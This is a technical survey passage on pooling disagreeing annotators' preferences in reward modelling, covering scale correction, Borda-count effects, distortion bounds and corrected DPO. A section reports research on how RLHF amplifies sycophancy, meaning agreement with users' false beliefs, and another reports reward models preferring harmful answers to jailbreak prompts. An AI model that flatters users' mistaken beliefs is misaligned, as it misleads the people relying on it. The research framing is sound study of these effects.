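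In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from two vendors may have stretched the rating scale by different amounts. Scale AI's annotators rated responses to general, science and coding prompts, and their scores cluster near −2 and +2. Translated's annotators rated responses to multilingual prompts, and their scores cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between responses. Because each vendor handled different prompts, it's impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right. The difference could affect training, because one loss function in HelpSteer2-Preference gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" pair, and so would give less weight to prompts whose annotators hedge.

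Benjamin and colleagues object to correcting for differences in scale use by standardizing each annotator's ratings (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation), because this confuses scale use with real differences. An annotator who happened to receive poor responses should have a low mean, and standardizing would erase that information. Shared calibration questions avoid the problem, but questions about circles capture only habits that carry over between topics, which accounted for about three-fifths of the variation in scale use.

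### Correcting each annotator's scale

*PEBS*, by Arnav Raj, estimates each annotator's baseline and stretch from their ordinary ratings. It starts with a reward model that has learned from everyone's pooled comparisons and gives each response a score r. It then fits a line for each annotator j:

rating = α_j r + β_j + error

The slope α_j is how many points the annotator's rating rises when the model's score rises by 1, and the offset β_j is the annotator's baseline. An annotator with only a few ratings gives a very uncertain line. If the random error has variance σ² and the annotator has rated n_j responses, the variance of the estimated slope is

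V_j = σ² / (n_j × variance of r over those responses)

PEBS therefore uses partial pooling, which pulls each estimate toward the population mean according to how uncertain it is:

corrected α_j = ω_j × (annotator's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (population mean)

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where τ² is the true variance of slopes between annotators. The weight comes from balancing two errors. Relying on the annotator's own estimate brings in its noise, and relying on the population mean ignores how the annotator really differs. The expected squared error of the blend is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ², which is smallest at the weight above. The offset gets the same treatment, with its own τ² and V.

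The true variance τ² is unknown, so PEBS estimates it by subtracting the average sampling variance of the estimated slopes from their variance, setting the result to zero if it is negative. Without this subtraction, estimation error would count as heterogeneity.

In PRISM, the offsets have a variance of 115.7 and the random error has a variance of about 552. After six ratings, the sampling variance of an offset is about 552 / 6 = 92, so the weight is 0.56. An annotator who seems to rate 20 points above average then gets a corrected offset of 11 points. After 20 ratings, the weight is 0.81 and the corrected offset rises to 16 points.

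Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM annotators by predicting ratings that he had held out:

| Line used for predictions | Typical error, in points | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Partially pooled lines | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes. The total improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, which is a stricter test. P-GenRM, a method that groups similar users, achieved 8.13% on that test.

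Partial pooling needs about five ratings per annotator to outperform a single line fitted to all annotators, and with around three it does worse. Even with enough data, predictions became less accurate for 28.1% of annotators. The method pulls estimates for annotators with few ratings most strongly toward the average, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minority groups.

On HelpSteer2, partial pooling failed badly with some models. That dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rated qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five annotators. He then trained several language models to predict only coherence. Partial pooling reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In the two failures, the model's predictions barely varied between responses. This makes a slope hard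 to estimate and may be the cause, but Raj treats the link as only a correlation. Five qualities are also a poor substitute for five people. In a separate test with actual annotators, the method worked on all three reward models Raj tried, including a smaller Llama model.

Partial pooling also does not change how the reward model ranks responses for any annotator with a positive slope α_j, because if r(A) > r(B), then α_j r(A) + β_j > α_j r(B) + β_j. One of the 1,394 annotators had a slightly negative slope, but the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% both before and after the correction.

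The correction therefore gives any two annotators with positive slopes the same ranking, even if one prefers response A and the other prefers response B. It also does not remove bias that the reward model learned from pooled comparisons. The offsets are ambiguous too, because a strict annotator and one who dislikes most of the responses can have the same low baseline.

The corrected rewards can still change a system that trains on them. Raj used them to relabel PRISM's comparisons and then trained new systems with DPO. Accuracy on held-out annotators' comparisons rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with Llama-3-8B and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with Mistral-7B. The proof doesn't cover this procedure because the training labels change.

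### Keeping the spread of opinion

Averaging loses information even when ratings are perfectly comparable. If every annotator rates one response 3, while half rate another response 1 and half rate it 5, both responses get a training target of 3. The second response's ratings have a variance of 4, but a model that predicts one number per response can only treat this variance as error. To avoid responses that many people hate, a developer would need the model to predict the distribution of ratings, for example the share of annotators who would give each score.

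Estimating a distribution of ratings usually takes more annotators than estimating their mean. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied how to estimate the distribution with fewer annotators. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 of these people to predict the distribution of answers from the other 19.

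The simple method pulls the observed distribution of answers toward the typical distribution over all questions. The more sophisticated method trains a small neural network on the individual answers. With answers on an 11-point scale, the network needed 54% fewer people to match the simple method's accuracy. When the researchers grouped the same answers into a 5-point scale, the network needed 44% fewer people, but with only two options it needed about 17 people to match the simple method with 18.

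This is because the simple method discards detail. It estimates how many people would answer 3 or lower by counting how many in the sample did, so it treats a 4 and an 11 the same. The network can use the exact answers. For example, if one person is usually harsh, how harsh they are about a particular question helps predict what others will think of it. Yes-or-no answers lack this detail.

When Kagrecha and colleagues evaluated the two methods with loss functions like those of reward models, the saving on a 5-point scale fell to 29%. Training the network also requires extra ratings. In their example of 10,000 questions with 20 ratings each, the network would reduce the total from 200,000 ratings to 160,000, a saving of 20%. This calculation assumes that the same people rate every question, which lets the network learn each person's habits. In HelpSteer2, however, few annotators rated the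 same responses. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest that with many missing ratings, the network might also need more training data and information about the questions and annotators.

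## Fitting one reward to pooled comparisons

Most preference datasets contain comparisons instead of ratings. With only two responses, the fitted reward gap is the log odds of the pooled win rate. With more responses, one reward usually can't reproduce all the win rates.

Three responses, A, B and C, have three pairwise win rates but only two independent reward gaps, since the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If every annotator has the same rewards, the win rates satisfy this constraint. When annotators' rewards differ, the win rates can violate it, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves with an example. No single reward function then matches all three win rates, so the fitted reward is a compromise among them.

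### What the fitted reward matches

The loss function determines the compromise. Suppose annotators compare responses i and j a total of n_ij times, and i wins a share p_ij of those comparisons. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(i) to zero gives

Σ_j n_ij σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ_j n_ij p_ij

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The fitted reward therefore matches each response's total wins, although it can be wrong about particular pairs. The annotators' mean reward doesn't appear in the equation.

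Real reward models compute a score from features of the response, such as the last hidden layer of a language model. Aouad and colleagues give the matching condition for this case. Let x be the difference between two responses' features, and let θ be the weights an annotator puts on those features, so that the annotator's reward gap is θ·x. The fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

E[σ(θ̂·x) x] = E[σ(θ·x) x]

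where the left side averages over pairs and the right side averages over pairs and annotators. This is a moment equation, meaning that it sets an average under the model equal to the same average in the data. If one of the features is length, for example, the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones by the same average amount in the model's predictions as in the annotators' choices.

### How much a strong preference counts

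Aouad and colleagues use the moment equation to work out how much influence each annotator has. They assume that the feature differences follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centered on zero, and find that

θ̂ is proportional to E[w(θ) θ], with w(θ) = E[σ(θ·x)(1 − σ(θ·x))]

The result follows from Stein's lemma, which states that E[g(θ·x) x] = Σθ E[g′(θ·x)] when x is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ. Applying the lemma to both sides of the moment equation cancels Σ, and the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ).

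The mean reward would use E[θ], which weights everyone equally. Pooling instead weights each annotator by the average variance of their answers, because σ(1 − σ) is the variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability σ. This variance is 0.25 for an annotator who is indifferent between two responses and 0.018 for one with a reward gap of 4. Annotators with stronger preferences therefore get smaller weights, because their answers are more predictable.

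Suppose responses vary independently in warmth and accuracy, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the annotators care only about warmth, with a weight of 1, and the other half care only about accuracy, with a weight of 10. In the mean reward, accuracy counts 10 times as much as warmth. But w is 0.207 for the first half and 0.039 for the second, so in the pooled reward accuracy counts only 1.9 times as much. A response that is 3 units warmer than another but 1 unit less accurate therefore scores 3.5 lower under the mean reward but higher under the pooled reward.

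With Gaussian features, an annotator with an extreme preference gets roughly one full vote, however much is at stake for them. As the annotator's θ grows, w shrinks in inverse proportion, so the product wθ levels off instead of falling to zero. Raising the accuracy weight in the example from 10 to 1,000 would change the ratio from 1.90 to 1.93. Aouad and colleagues' claim that training ignores annotators in the limit of very strong preferences is therefore too pessimistic for Gaussian features.

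Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They show that if annotators answer without random error, and which annotator labels a comparison doesn't depend on its content, then pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking one annotator at random and letting that person decide everything.

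Aouad and colleagues tested how far off a pooled reward can be by simulating annotators with "digital twins", language-model personas calibrated to real people. The standard method's weights were 63° away from the mean weights, and its reward disagreed with the population's true preferences on 12% of comparisons. If the features had varied equally in every direction, that angle would have reversed 35% of pairs, so much of the error in the weights was probably in directions where the responses differed little.

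### Shrinkage when annotators disagree

For a single pair of responses, a simple formula describes how much disagreement reduces the learned gap. Suppose annotators' gaps G are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The pooled win rate E[σ(G)] has no exact closed form, but replacing the logistic function σ with the similarly shaped normal cumulative distribution function Φ gives a good approximation.

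The slope of σ(z) at zero is 1/4, and the slope of Φ(cz) is c/√(2π). Setting these equal gives c = √(π/8), or about 0.63, and the two curves then stay within 2 percentage points of each other everywhere. Now let Z be a standard normal variable independent of G. Since Φ(cG) is the chance that Z falls below cG,

E[Φ(cG)] = P(Z − cG ≤ 0)

Z − cG is normal with mean −cm and variance 1 + c²s², so this probability equals Φ(cm / √(1 + c²s²)). Converting back to the logistic function gives

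pooled win rate ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

The learned gap is the log odds of the win rate, so it is approximately the mean gap divided by √(1 + πs²/8). With a mean gap of 2:

| Standard deviation of gaps | Pooled win rate | Learned gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.777 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.578 | 0.32 |

At a standard deviation of 5, the exact win rate is 0.647, so the formula is accurate there even though the scale transition term gave an impossible −0.12. When the spread is large, the learned gap is close to 1.6 × m/s, so doubling everyone's gaps barely changes it.

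The formula never changes the sign of the gap, so it can't describe the population of 70 annotators against 30, where asymmetry caused the reversal. With that population's mean and variance, it would predict a learned gap of −0.29, but the true value is +0.07.

With more than two responses, shrinkage can still put them in the wrong order, even if every distribution of gaps is symmetric. For example, suppose a baseline response has a reward of 0 for every annotator and response A has a reward of 1 for every annotator. Response B's rewards vary across annotators, following a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. If annotators compare A and B only with the baseline, the learned gaps are 1.0 for A and 0.61 for B. The reward model therefore ranks A first, although B's mean reward is twice as high. It also predicts that A would win about 60% of direct comparisons with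 B, when B would actually win 57% of them.

### The Borda count

Suppose the developer now collects equal numbers of all three comparisons. No single reward fits them, and the best compromise gives A a reward of 0.75 and B a reward of 0.84, with the baseline at 0:

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over baseline | 0.731 | 0.679 |
| B over baseline | 0.647 | 0.699 |
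| B over A | 0.575 | 0.523 |

Every fitted rate is wrong by about 5 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each response's total. B now comes first because it wins 61% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 58%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If every pair is equally likely to appear in the data and the reward model can give each response any score, the learned rewards rank responses by their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues show that the implicit reward in DPO produces the same ranking.

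The proof uses the equation for total wins, which sets predicted totals equal to actual totals. Suppose A has a higher Borda count than B, but the model gives A the same reward or a lower one. The model would then predict a win rate for A no higher than B's against any opponent, so A's predicted total over all opponents would be no higher than B's. This contradicts the equation, because A's actual total is higher. A must therefore have the higher reward.

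Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda order matches the order of mean rewards. Annotators' deviations from each response's mean reward must be independent from one response to another and have the same distribution for every response, and small differences between these deviations must be possible. For every pair of responses, the win rate is then the same increasing function of the gap between their mean rewards. A response with a higher mean reward therefore has a higher win rate against any given opponent than a response with a lower one.

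The three-response example breaks this condition because annotators agree about A and disagree about B. Real preferences probably break it often, since opinions vary more about a joke than about a correct sum. Someone who likes one long answer also tends to like others, so the deviations aren't independent either.

In one simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's reward equaled its number for every annotator. From 0.8 upward, half the annotators valued the response at twice its number and half at zero, so the mean reward still equaled the number. The learned reward followed the Borda count and dropped sharply at 0.8. The response numbered 1.0 has the highest mean reward, but its Borda count is the same as that of the response numbered 0.45.

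When each annotator chooses consistently, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. An annotator's favorite gets the top percentile whether they like it slightly more or far more than the next response. Ignoring the strength of preferences hurts minorities with a lot at stake, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gives full weight to extreme preferences could cater to whoever holds them. The Borda count also rewards tactical answers, because annotators can help a favorite by voting against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other response.

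Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked at pooled labels in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot:

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
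| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model still prefers the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. This shows that mixing labels with different purposes can cause harm, but it is weak evidence about the Borda count in particular, because a model that learned the exact average of the two rewards might also fall in between.

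### Which pairs the annotators compared

In the three-response example, the order of A and B depends on how often annotators compare them directly. If annotators compare each of them with the baseline equally often, B ranks first only when direct comparisons between A and B make up more than about 22% of the data. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

Adding a response can have the same effect. Suppose the dataset gains a second plain response, also worth 0 to everyone, and annotators again compare all pairs equally often. A now wins 62.9% of its comparisons on average and B wins 62.3%, so A moves into first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and a majority still prefers B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result, that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by mean reward even if the majority agrees with the mean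 reward on every pair.

A small change in how often a response is sampled can reverse the learned ranking of two others. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of annotators and three responses. The first group gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean reward, and the learned reward ranks it first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses. When the third response makes up 4%, the learned reward ranks the first response above the second.

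Another of their examples concerns the length of summaries. Three equally large groups have these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest mean reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against short summaries and the same share against long ones. For instance, two groups mildly prefer medium to short, and together they narrowly outweigh the third group's strong preference for short. The learned reward is therefore highest for medium summaries, even though no group likes them very much.

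Shirali and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model. They relabeled HH-RLHF as if three groups had annotated it, one preferring long text, one short and one medium, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. The resulting reward model agreed with the mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a model trained with DPO agreed on 67.4%. Using labels on which all three groups agreed raised both figures by about 4 percentage points, so pooling caused only part of the error. This remedy needs far more annotation.

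To find out how common this sensitivity is with real opinions, they used 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They divided respondents by political party and estimated each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that chose it. They then computed the Borda ranking of the answers, first with every answer equally likely to appear in a comparison and then with other sampling proportions.

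For 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%), the ranking of answers could change under different sampling proportions, and for 136 of these the top answer could change. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues call this shift modest, but for a question with four answers it could mean almost never sampling one of them. Sampling in RLHF may be at least that uneven, because the responses usually come from a language model that produces some kinds of answer much more often than others.

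One of the questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The mean reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The Borda count ranked the next mildest answer first, although every group ranked it only second or third. Moving 20% of the sampling probability was enough to change the winner.

The Borda ranking matched the mean-reward ranking on most questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this may be because the parties often answered similarly. The method also understates disagreement by treating each party as a single person who answers with some randomness. An answer's share measures how popular it is within the party, not how strongly its supporters feel. The surveys show that sampling can change a ranking of real opinions, but the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens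 with AI responses.

### How much average reward can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this loss can get, using a quantity from voting theory called distortion. In its model, each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses A over B with probability σ(γ × gap), where the gap is A's utility minus B's and γ is the same for everyone. Distortion is the highest average utility any system could achieve, divided by the average utility of the system that training produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that training can lose half the achievable utility.

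They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward. Nash learning looks for a system whose responses win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other system. Such a system always exists if it can choose at random among several responses. In the three-response example, it would always choose B, which beats both of the others, and adding more plain responses wouldn't change that. But Nash learning wouldn't fix a reversal on a single pair. With 70 annotators against 30, it would still choose A, which wins 51.7% of the time, and it would still choose medium summaries.

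| Method | No limit on how far training moves the system | With a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about γ, and at most proportional to γ² | At least exponential in γ, or unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |
| Lowest possible for any method | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |

The bounds assume unlimited data, and the last row assumes one comparison per annotator. Some loss is then unavoidable, because populations with different mean rewards can produce identical comparisons.

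The bound for Nash learning comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Let u be an annotator's utility for the trained system's response and v their utility for the best system's response. The trained system's margin, meaning its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, is 2σ(γ(u − v)) − 1. For positive gaps, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 1/4. It also lies above the straight line from its value at zero to its value at the largest possible gap, γ. That line has a slope of ℓ = (σ(γ) − 1/2)/γ. Together the two lines give

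margin ≤ 2γ(u/4 − ℓv)

Nash learning guarantees an average margin of at least zero, so the trained system's average utility across annotators is at least 4ℓ times the best possible. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), or γ / (4σ(γ) − 2).

This is 1.08 when γ is 1, 2.53 when γ is 5 and 5.00 when γ is 10. If the logistic curve were a straight line, the two slopes would be equal and nothing would be lost. The guarantee weakens as γ rises because annotators' choices become more predictable and contain less information about how strongly they feel.

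RLHF does much worse when there is a limit on how far training can move the system, as there normally is. Without a limit, only the top-ranked response matters, but with one, the system has to divide its probability among several responses according to their learned rewards. Errors in the sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter as well as errors in their order.

These distortion values are all worst cases, and they depend on where the utility scale's zero is set. If the best system has an average utility of 0.3 and the trained one 0.1, the distortion is 3. Adding 0.5 to every utility would reduce the distortion to 1.33 without changing any annotator's choices. Comparing distortion across methods is therefore more informative than any single value.

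A system can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to systems that have some information about their users, for example from account settings, and can respond differently to different people. Training a separate system for each group is easy if the groups don't overlap. If they do, as with teachers and parents, a developer might need a system for every combination of groups, and ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations.

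Groupwise learning from human feedback trains one system so that no fixed mix of responses beats it by much within any group. With enough data, each group gets the same bound on distortion that Nash learning gives the whole population. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups require more. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the system is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

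Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it received about 93% of the achievable utility instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than open-ended text, and the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

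### What optimization does to a small tilt

Pooling often produces a learned reward gap close to zero. The medium summaries, for example, lead by only 0.013. Whether such a small gap matters depends on how hard the developer optimizes against the reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect of optimization on any behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their result holds for any fixed reward, including one that pooling has distorted. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, and let β again be the strength of the training penalty. The ideal trained system changes the frequency of the behavior by

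Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where both terms are calculated over the original system's responses. The behavior becomes more common if it occurs disproportionately among responses with high values of exp(r/β). When optimization is weak, the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the behavior − mean reward without it) / β

where p is the original frequency of the behavior. A behavior that the original system almost never shows therefore changes little at first. Under strong optimization the average rewards are no longer a reliable guide, because a few responses with very high rewards can dominate exp(r/β) and even reverse the direction of the change.

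Suppose a system originally writes short, medium and long summaries equally often. With β at 0.1, the tilt of 0.013 raises the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36%. Optimizing the mean reward would have reduced it to 2%, so most of the damage comes from failing to make that reduction rather than from the tilt. With β at 0.01, the same tilt raises the share to 64%.

Best-of-N sampling is even more sensitive. It generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. If only length affected the reward, best-of-16 would return a medium summary 99.8% of the time, and a tilt of 0.013 would have the same effect as a tilt of 13. In practice, many other qualities affect the reward and would mostly outweigh such a small difference.

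Shapira and colleagues tested whether a tilt in a reward model predicts the effect of optimizing against it. The tilt they studied comes from annotators who favor agreement, not from pooling people who disagree, but optimization acts on both in the same way. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N sampling returned more agreeing answers on those questions and fewer on the questions where the reward models favored correction.

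## Correcting a reward learned from pooled comparisons

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't remove aggregation bias, because populations with opposite mean rewards can produce exactly the same data. In the example used so far, 70 annotators mildly prefer A and 30 strongly prefer B. The table sets it beside a population in which the strong minority prefers A:

| Strong minority prefers | Gaps of the 70 | Gaps of the 30 | A's win rate | Mean gap |
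| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | +1 | −4 | 0.517 | −0.5 |
| A | −0.763 | +4 | 0.517 | +0.67 |

If each row of the dataset holds one anonymous answer, we can learn only that A wins 51.7% of the time for this pair. That number is not enough to determine which response has the higher mean reward.

Comparing A and B with other responses doesn't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, any deterministic algorithm will put responses in the wrong order by mean reward for some population. Their proof covers annotators who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to annotators who make random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and to algorithms that only have to do slightly better than guessing.

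One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds indifferent annotators until they make up 99% of the total. The mean rewards stay the same, but 99% of the answers are now random, so every win rate lies between 0.495 and 0.505. A larger multiplier, with more indifferent annotators to match, moves the win rates even closer to 0.5, whichever response has the higher mean reward. So for any fixed number of comparisons, there is a population for which an algorithm can do little better than guess which response that is.

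Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can recover the variance of annotators' gaps from anonymous comparisons. A developer therefore can't calculate the scale transition term from those comparisons alone. To correct the reward, the developer has to add either an assumption about the population or a different kind of data.

### Assuming symmetric disagreement

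Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator still uses anonymous comparisons, but it assumes that annotators' rewards are spread symmetrically around the mean, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. Many economic models of choice make the stronger assumption that tastes follow a normal distribution.

Symmetric disagreement can't reverse the ranking of two responses, so the one with the higher mean reward always wins a majority of their comparisons. It still distorts how far the win rate is from one half, and the standard loss fits that distance. The sign estimator ignores it. It looks for the reward whose ordering agrees with as many individual votes as possible, which means minimizing

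−E[(2Y − 1) × sign(r(A) − r(B))]

where Y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. An ordering that sides with the majority on every pair does best, and under symmetry the mean reward provides one.

In the earlier example with a baseline response, B has the higher mean reward, but the standard loss ranks A first if annotators compare the two directly too rarely. The sign estimator ranks B first in any mix of comparisons that includes all three pairs, because B beats A and both beat the baseline.

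In general, the method recovers only the order of the mean rewards, not the sizes of the gaps between them. If rewards are weighted sums of features and the responses vary enough, it also recovers the direction of the mean weights. Their overall scale remains unknown, but a developer can compensate for that by adjusting the training penalty β.

Ignoring the margins slows learning. The angle between the estimated and true weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Aouad and colleagues note that the errors of earlier methods for such general populations shrink like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving those errors would take about a thousand times as much data.

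The loss is also hard to minimize, because a small change in the reward usually doesn't change any ordering, so the gradient is usually zero. Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve and sharpen it as training proceeds. The usual shortcut is to substitute a convex loss, but that would bring the bias back, since the logistic loss is itself such a substitute.

On their simulated population of 200 digital twins, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The researchers had not made the personas' preferences symmetric, so the method seems to work despite some asymmetry. But the personas disagreed only mildly, with two of them differing on average by about 10 percentage points in their chance of choosing a given response. The estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated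 these differences.

The 70/30 population badly violates the symmetry assumption. The minority's gap is 3.5 below the mean, so symmetry would require another 30% of annotators at 3.5 above it, and there are none. The sign estimator follows the 51.7% majority and ranks A first, as the standard loss does. Pooled comparisons can't reveal this asymmetry, so a developer has to judge from other knowledge whether some minority has much more at stake than everyone else, which is when pooling does the most harm.

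### Two answers from each annotator

Suppose A wins half its comparisons with B. If everyone is indifferent, one person's answers to the same question on two occasions will match half the time. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two answers will nearly always match. A dataset that links even two answers per person therefore gives some information about disagreement.

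Shirali and colleagues use such links to correct DPO. Standard DPO predicts a win rate of σ(h), where h is the implicit reward gap of the system in training. Their version, first-order corrected DPO, adds the scale transition term:

predicted win rate = σ(h) + (α/2) σ″(h) V

Here V is the variance of annotators' gaps, and α sets the strength of the correction. The Taylor expansion implies α = 1, and α = 0 gives standard DPO.

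To estimate V, they train a second model on pairs of comparisons by the same annotator. This model predicts the chance that one person makes two particular choices, and the researchers then apply it to the same pair of responses twice. Let q be an annotator's probability of choosing A. The chance of choosing A both times is J₁ = E[q²], and the chance of choosing A and then B is J₂ = E[q(1 − q)]. Their sum is E[q], the pooled win rate, so

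J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² = E[q²] − E[q]² = Var(q)

This is the variance of annotators' probabilities, and the correction needs the variance of their gaps. Near the mean gap m, each unit of gap changes the probability by about σ′(m). Dividing by the square of that slope gives

V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(m)²

Training uses the system's current gap h in place of m. The second model can learn from people's answers to different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate then depends on how well that model generalizes.

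For the 70 and 30 annotators, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.018, and their variance is 0.107. At the true mean gap of −0.5, the slope is 0.235, so the estimate of V is about 1.9, while the true variance is 5.25. The estimate is too low because the logistic curve flattens out, so the minority's strong preference moves its probability much less than a straight line would. With α = 1, the corrected formula predicts a win rate of 0.433 at a gap of −0.5, but the actual rate is 0.517. Matching the actual rate would require an α of about 2.5.

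In a simulation, Shirali and colleagues found that stronger corrections worked better. They arranged 40 responses in a circle and created three equal groups of annotators with favorites ten steps apart. Standard DPO preferred the middle group's favorite, although the mean reward was highest near the other two groups' favorites. With α = 1, the corrected version preferred responses near those two, and larger values of α brought it closer to the ideal system. Underestimated variance is a plausible reason that stronger corrections worked better, but that is an inference from the example of 70 and 30.

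Too strong a correction causes a different problem. At h = 0 the slope of the logistic function is 1/4 and its third derivative is −1/8, so the slope of the predicted win rate there is

1/4 − αV/16

This reaches zero when αV is 4. When αV is larger, the curve slopes downward around a gap of zero, so a slightly larger gap in A's favor predicts fewer wins for A, and one win rate can fit several gaps. With the true variance of 5.25 and α = 1, a win rate of 0.517 fits gaps of −0.89, −0.23 and +1.20, so it doesn't determine which response is better.

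No single value of α suits every population. With α = 2.5 and the variance estimate recalculated at each candidate gap, the only gap that fits the 70 and 30 annotators is about −0.5, which is correct. But if half the annotators have a gap of −1 and half have a gap of +5, the mean gap is +2 and A wins 63% of comparisons, so even standard DPO ranks A first. With α = 2.5, the only gap that fits this second population is about −0.9, so the correction reverses DPO's correct ranking.

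### Labels from every type of annotator

With richer data, a developer can recover the mean gap without any approximation. Suppose the population consists of K equally common types of annotator, and one person of each type labels every pair. If the types have gaps G₁ to G_K, the chance that everyone chooses A is the product of the σ(G) terms, and the chance that everyone chooses B is the product of the σ(−G) terms. Since σ(G)/σ(−G) = exp(G), the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are

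exp(G₁ + … + G_K) = exp(K × mean gap)

The mean gap therefore equals the log odds of unanimous votes divided by K. Shirali and colleagues use this in a DPO loss that multiplies the system's gap by K and discards every split vote.

In their test with three simulated groups, unanimous labels raised reward models' agreement with the mean reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew votes for each pair until all three groups agreed, so these figures show the benefit of unanimous labels without accounting for the votes they threw away.

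This can require a very large number of judgments. To represent the 70 and 30 annotators, each panel would need seven people from the majority and three from the minority. Such a panel would be unanimous about once in 10,000 attempts. Unanimous panels would choose B about 150 times as often as A, which gives the correct mean gap of −0.5, but each usable label would take about 100,000 individual judgments.

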